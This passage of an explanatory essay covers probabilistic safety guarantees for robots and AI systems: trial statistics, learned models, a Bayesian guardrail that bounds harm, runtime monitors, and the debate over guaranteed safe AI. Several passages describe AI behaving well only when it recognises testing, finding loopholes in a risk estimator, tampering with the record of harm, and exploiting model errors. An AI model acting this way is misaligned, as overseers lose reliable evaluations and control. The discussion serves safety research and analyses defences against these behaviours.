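and a higher slip probability would make it lower still. So either the slip probability is at most 0.01, or the engineer has seen something that happens less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that the trials support "at most 0.01" with 95% confidence. The guarantee for ten crossings becomes "no collision with probability at least 0.904, if the estimate is one of the 95% that hold".

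The 95% applies to the test, not to this particular robot. Whatever the true slip probability is, an engineer who makes the claim only after 299 clean crossings has less than a 5% chance of making it falsely. But if a factory builds only robots that slip with probability 0.011, about one in 27 will pass the test, and the claim will be false for every robot that passes.

The two figures also depend on different things. A hundred crossings instead of ten would lower the guaranteed probability but leave the confidence at 95%. With 459 clean trials instead of 299, the confidence would rise to 99% and the guaranteed probability would still be 0.904.

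Multiplying 0.95 by 0.904 to get 0.859 would treat 95% as the chance that this robot's slip probability is below the limit, which the trials alone do not establish. An engineer who wants a single figure can calculate one for the whole procedure of testing the robot and using it only if it passes. The risk is highest at a slip probability of about 0.0033, because a robot that slips more often is more likely to fail the test, and one that slips less often is less likely to collide. A robot with that slip probability passes 37% of the time and then has a 3.2% chance of a collision in ten crossings, if someone is always in the doorway. The chance, before testing, that the robot passes and then collides is therefore at most 1.2%, but this limit does not apply to a robot that has already passed.

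A single slip in the 299 trials would raise the limit to about 0.016 and lower the guarantee for ten crossings to 0.853. The engineer can't ignore the slip and start again, because a robot that gets enough attempts will eventually produce 299 clean crossings in a row, even if it slips often.

As a rule of thumb, supporting a failure probability limit of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so low limits need a great many trials. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds for large-scale use of one failure per ten thousand items for robots that handle objects, and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. By this rule, a robot would have to handle about 30,000 items without a failure, which would take a few weeks, while aircraft would need about three billion flight hours without one.

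### Trials that do not resemble the job

The calculation assumes that the trials are representative of the later crossings. Suppose, as before, that the floor is wet one time in fifty, and that the robot slips half the time on a wet floor and never on a dry one. An engineer who runs every trial on one dry afternoon will never see a slip. Running a thousand times as many trials that afternoon would make the calculated limit on the slip probability a thousand times lower, but the true probability would still be 0.01.

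He and colleagues write the quantity that matters as an average over scenarios:

$$R = E_{x \sim P}[f(x)],$$

where x is a scenario, f(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if not, and P is the distribution of scenarios in real use. A simulator draws its scenarios from some other distribution, so even a perfect estimate of the simulated failure rate can be far below R.

One approach divides the surroundings into variables that the system does not affect, such as the weather, and variables that react to it, such as people. For those that react, it assumes the worst behaviour that laws and expert knowledge do not rule out. The doorway model already makes this division, since it assigns a probability to the slip but not to the person's actions. Testing cannot replace this approach, because people may behave differently later. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of drivers who become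 more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which a million safe miles with cautious drivers would not cover.

The same paper raises a worse case, in which an AI system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. The system itself would cause the difference between its behaviour in tests and in use, rather than an accidental change in conditions such as a wet floor. More trials of the same kind would only make the evaluators more confident in a wrong estimate.

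He and colleagues want engineers to prove that R is below a threshold, and then lower that threshold step by step, instead of trying to prove complex robots safe in every scenario. They consider this almost as feasible as testing in simulation and as reliable as a worst-case proof. I think they overstate its reliability. They recommend drawing scenarios from a model of how scenarios are distributed, so a theorem about those samples is only as reliable as the model's match with what happens on the road.

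### Building the whole model from data

A doorway model needs one number, but a model of a moving machine needs the probability of each possible next state from each current state. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate all these probabilities from recorded movements, without assuming a formula for how the machine moves or a particular distribution for the noise.

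Each record contains a state, an action and the state that followed. The method places a small bell-shaped bump at each record and adds them up, so the total is high where similar movements were common. Dividing by the corresponding total for the starting states gives an estimate of how likely each next state is. The method then divides the space of states into cells and bounds the probability of moving from one cell to another above and below. The result is an interval Markov decision process, and the usual recursion over the worst-case probabilities finds a policy and its guarantee.

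The cells must be small enough that the machine behaves similarly throughout each one. The required size depends on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the probabilities change from one state to the next. Many earlier methods require the user to know this constant, but Zhang and Soudjani estimate it from the same data.

With n records and d state variables, the error in the estimated probabilities shrinks in proportion to

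$$n^{-1/(3+d)}.$$

For two variables, halving the error takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data. A robot with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed has four variables, so halving the error takes 128 times as much, and reducing it to a tenth takes ten million times as much.

Zhang and Soudjani call their guarantees asymptotic. To get a simple error bound, they drop terms that become negligible as the number of records grows without limit. The bound therefore leaves out the size of those terms at any fixed number of records, such as 10,000. An engineer using it knows that enough data will make the model accurate, but not whether the available data are enough. The 299-trial bound does not have this problem because it holds for exactly 299 trials.

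The theorem also assumes that the records start from states drawn uniformly from the whole region of interest. This is easy in a simulator, but someone would have to start a real robot at full speed half a metre from a wall as often as in any other state. The theorem further assumes that the probabilities change smoothly from state to state. This is doubtful near a door frame, where a difference of a centimetre can determine whether the robot passes through or bounces off.

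### Bounding harm over many theories

An alternative is to keep many candidate models and weight them by how well they fit the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that works this way. Before each action, the guardrail computes a bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

They compare the candidate models, or theories, to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions of harm could give a lower figure than the right member's prediction. Taking the highest prediction is safe because the right member's cannot be higher. If some members are more credible than others, the guardrail should also account for credibility, or a single member with an implausible theory could block every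 action.

The credibility of a theory τ is its posterior probability given the data D, written P(τ | D). By Bayes' theorem, this is proportional to the prior probability of τ times the probability of D under τ. Let h(τ) be the probability under τ that the proposed action causes harm, and let τ* be the true theory. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ that maximizes P(τ | D) · h(τ).

For independent data, such as crossings on randomly chosen occasions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability of all. The bound then follows in one line. By the choice of τ̃,

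$$P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*),$$

and P(τ̃ | D) is no larger than P(τ* | D), so h(τ̃) must be at least h(τ*). The cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as there really is.

Suppose three theories with equal priors give slip probabilities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its slip probability and uses the theory with the largest product. After 100 crossings with one slip, the products are 0.0016, 0.0039 and 0.0057, so the guardrail uses a slip probability of 0.02. After 500 crossings with five slips, they are 0.0012, 0.0063 and 0.0026, so it uses 0.01.

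The theorem guarantees that the bound holds from some point on, but nobody can tell when that point has been reached. If the true value is 0.02, the guardrail still has a 13% chance of using too low a value after 500 crossings.

An agent that chooses its own actions also influences what it observes, so its data are not independent. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 1. But it is unlikely to collapse, for a reason that also underlies the supermartingale certificates. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. False theories sometimes fit the data better than the true one by luck, but if the true theory generates the data, W does not rise on average. A quantity like this is as unlikely to multiply as a gambler's money in a fair game. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. In general, with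 probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D) \ge \delta\,P(\tau^*) \quad\text{at all times.}$$

The guardrail can use this to make a shortlist that probably contains the true theory. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined probability is at most 1, so if α is below δP(τ*), the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory on the list is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action the agent ever considers.

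For example, let δ be 0.05 and suppose the true theory had a prior probability above 0.1, so that α can be 0.005. Four theories have these posterior probabilities and predictions:

| Posterior probability | Predicted harm | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.001 | yes |
| 0.290 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.008 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.002 | 0.9 | no |

The bound is 0.2, although the average prediction is 0.007. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action because of a theory whose probability is below 1%.

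Bengio and colleagues tested this caution on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, but a reward above a certain level blows up the machine and ends the game. There are 1,024 theories about how the rewards depend on the arms' features. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as a simple guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse.

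The theorem covers only the very cautious settings, not the ones that left the agent free to earn something. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001.

Both bounds also require the true theory to be among the candidates. If every candidate assumes a dry floor, no amount of data will make the guardrail assign any probability to a wet one. Bengio and colleagues list this requirement as an open problem. They also list the amount of computation needed to find the posterior probabilities, which a neural network would have to approximate.

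### When the model is wrong

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a simple allowance for things a model leaves out. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies its specification in the model for n steps. The model is right at every step with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

and whenever it is, the proof applies. With ε = 0.001, this is 0.990 for ten steps and 0.368 for a thousand.

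The formula applies only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that all earlier steps were free of errors. If ε is only an average for each step and the errors may be linked in any way, then, as with correlated slips, only the weaker bound 1 − nε holds, which guarantees nothing over a thousand steps. At the doorway, a 1% allowance for model errors over ten crossings lowers the guarantee from 0.904 to about 0.894.

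Someone has to justify the value of ε. One way is to run the robot and count how often its observations contradict the model. About 3,000 steps without a contradiction would support ε ≤ 0.001 with 95% confidence, provided that the sensors would detect an error. This again assumes that the trials resemble the robot's actual job, and that assumption is harder to defend here.

Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 routes through a hospital. Its model is right about 999 of them but wrongly predicts that the other, which runs through a busy ward, is the fastest. A robot that picks routes at random takes the bad route once in a thousand trips on average, so ε = 0.001 is correct. A robot that always picks the route with the best predicted time takes the bad route on every trip, so ε = 1, even though the model and the building are the same.

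Any agent that searches for the highest predicted score, hostile or not, tends to find places where the prediction is too high. An ε measured under one policy therefore does not carry over to a policy that optimises harder. A safe ε would have to hold for every action in every state the agent can reach, and testing cannot show this when there are too many states to visit.

A guardrail has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. They also describe an agent that interferes with the record of harm. The right theory predicts when harm happens, and a rival theory predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, the two make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them. If α is small enough, both will probably stay on the shortlist. If the right theory also counts tampering as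 harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the record. It has to block that first attempt, because data from a broken recorder would favour the wrong theory.

### Watching the assumptions

Designers can also check the model while the system is running, as Fulton and Platzer's model monitor does for the cruise control. Such a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup when it detects that one of the proof's assumptions has failed. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its designers validated under particular conditions. On the road, the car has to keep checking whether those conditions hold, and determine what a drop in visibility or a degraded sensor means for safety. Zou argues that models trained to predict what usually comes next are not built for this. Such a model may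 have learned that crashes are more common in fog without representing which of the car's safety claims depend on clear air.

Some assumptions are easier to monitor than others. One measurement can refute "the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s²", but refuting "the robot slips with probability at most 0.01" takes many crossings. If the slip probability is 0.01, a monitor that raises the alarm after four slips in a hundred crossings would give a false alarm in about 2% of hundred-crossing runs. If the floor is now wet on one crossing in five instead of one in fifty, the robot slips on one crossing in ten, and the fourth slip comes after 40 crossings on average. If someone is always in the doorway, there are four collisions before the alarm. A moisture sensor would be better because it can detect the broken assumption before anyone gets hurt.

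The model allows the person in the doorway to do anything, so the monitor doesn't need to check what they do. This is one practical advantage of leaving a choice open.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that switching a system off is not always safe, for example when it is controlling a moving car, and calls for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In the paper's driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road. The backup still needs a proof, which has to start from whatever state the system is in when the alarm sounds.

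The train that must stop before point e shows how demanding this is. At 20 m/s, it needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry track, and 250 metres at 0.8 m/s² on a wet one. Suppose the main controller assumes a dry track and the monitor detects water 220 metres before e. The alarm is correct and the backup brakes as hard as it can, but the train still passes e. To prevent this, the main controller would have to keep 250 metres free whenever the track *might* become wet. A warning five seconds before the brakes weaken would reduce that to about 228 metres. So the main controller can rely on the stronger assumption of a dry track only to the extent that the monitor warns early.

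*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests deploying a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless a verifier approves it for another. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they do not by themselves remove the accumulated risk of model error, because a hundred periods of ten steps are still a thousand steps. That risk falls when people use what they learn between periods to correct the model.

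### Estimates or guarantees

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that it will soon produce strong guarantees about the physical world. They argue that a proof is about symbols, and that a physical model gives an estimate of what a machine will do. They cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely, or even that a broken transistor would not stop the program.

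The critics expect the most important threats to be the hardest to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed data about the body's initial state. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would still not know whether the physical machine matches the proof's description.

This last point seems right to me, but the virus example only partly works as an objection. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If these are identified by a list of sequences, a program can check for them by comparing strings, much as it can check a speed limit, and the proof needs no biology. But the paper also calls for an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence is below a bound. That does require biology, so the objection fully applies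 to it.

Defenders of AI safety proofs reply with an analogy to bridge engineering. Engineers design bridges using equations, tables of material strengths and rules for applying them, and people rightly trust those bridges for decades. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. An AI could design a bridge and attach a proof that the design follows every rule, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI.

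The most important point in the exchange is the sceptics' reply that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses. The problem is the same as with the robot that has a thousand routes, except that the designer is now hostile, and a proof that the design follows the rules does not show that the bridge will stand.

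Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with others, draw the opposite conclusion from the threat of hostile AI. They hold that only mathematical proof can give assurance against a powerful adversary, because tests cannot rule out an attack that nobody tried. They propose building up from simple sensors and chips that engineers can prove, from physics, will meet their specifications and reveal tampering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks models that provably follow from physical law near the top of its scale of world models, well above simulators learned from data. Only a specification that holds in every possible world ranks higher, since it needs no world model.

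Their argument shows that testing is not enough, but it does not show that proof is enough. An adversary can attack whatever the model omits, and attackers have already broken formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. The joint paper also concedes that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. It describes guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio and says there may be other ways to get quantitative guarantees.

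The paper answers the complaint that the world is too complex to model. It argues that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for them, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I find this only half convincing. A safety proof needs a model that covers every plan, while an attacker needs to predict only one that works. A model accurate enough for an AI to use may also be too opaque for people to check.

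Defenders concede that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and say the aim is to bound their probability and limit the damage. Critics accept that formal methods are useful for code. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a bound on physical failure should be called a "guarantee". The Singapore Consensus of 2025 accepts both certain and probabilistic guarantees but treats them as research goals, a more modest position than Tegmark and Omohundro's.

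### What cheaper proofs change

Formal proofs used to take specialists months. In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* described how AI could do much of this work. One language model would translate mathematics from prose into a formal language, another would search for proofs, and a small program would check each proof. The successful translations and proofs would then become training data for both models. The paper predicted a complete system within years. By late 2026, AI systems could write machine-checked proofs of difficult theorems, so the labor of writing proofs was becoming less of an obstacle.

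This helps most where the model is exact. A program's code and the rules of its programming language fully determine what it should do, so a proof about them leaves only the hardware and the specification in doubt. It also helps when a proof is long and tedious, as for a robot with thousands of states.

An automated prover can still prove the wrong statement. Suppose it translates "no collision" as "the centre of the robot never coincides with the centre of a person". The robot could still run someone over, even if the proof is correct. If the system can also choose its own assumptions, it can keep adding them until the proof goes through, and if two of them contradict each other, it can prove anything. Someone who understands the doorway therefore has to read the specification and the assumptions, even if nobody reads the proof.

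AI can suggest better models and pick the most informative experiments, but someone still has to run them. To support a slip probability of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, the robot needs 2,995 crossings without a slip, which takes about 50 hours at one crossing a minute, however fast the prover is.
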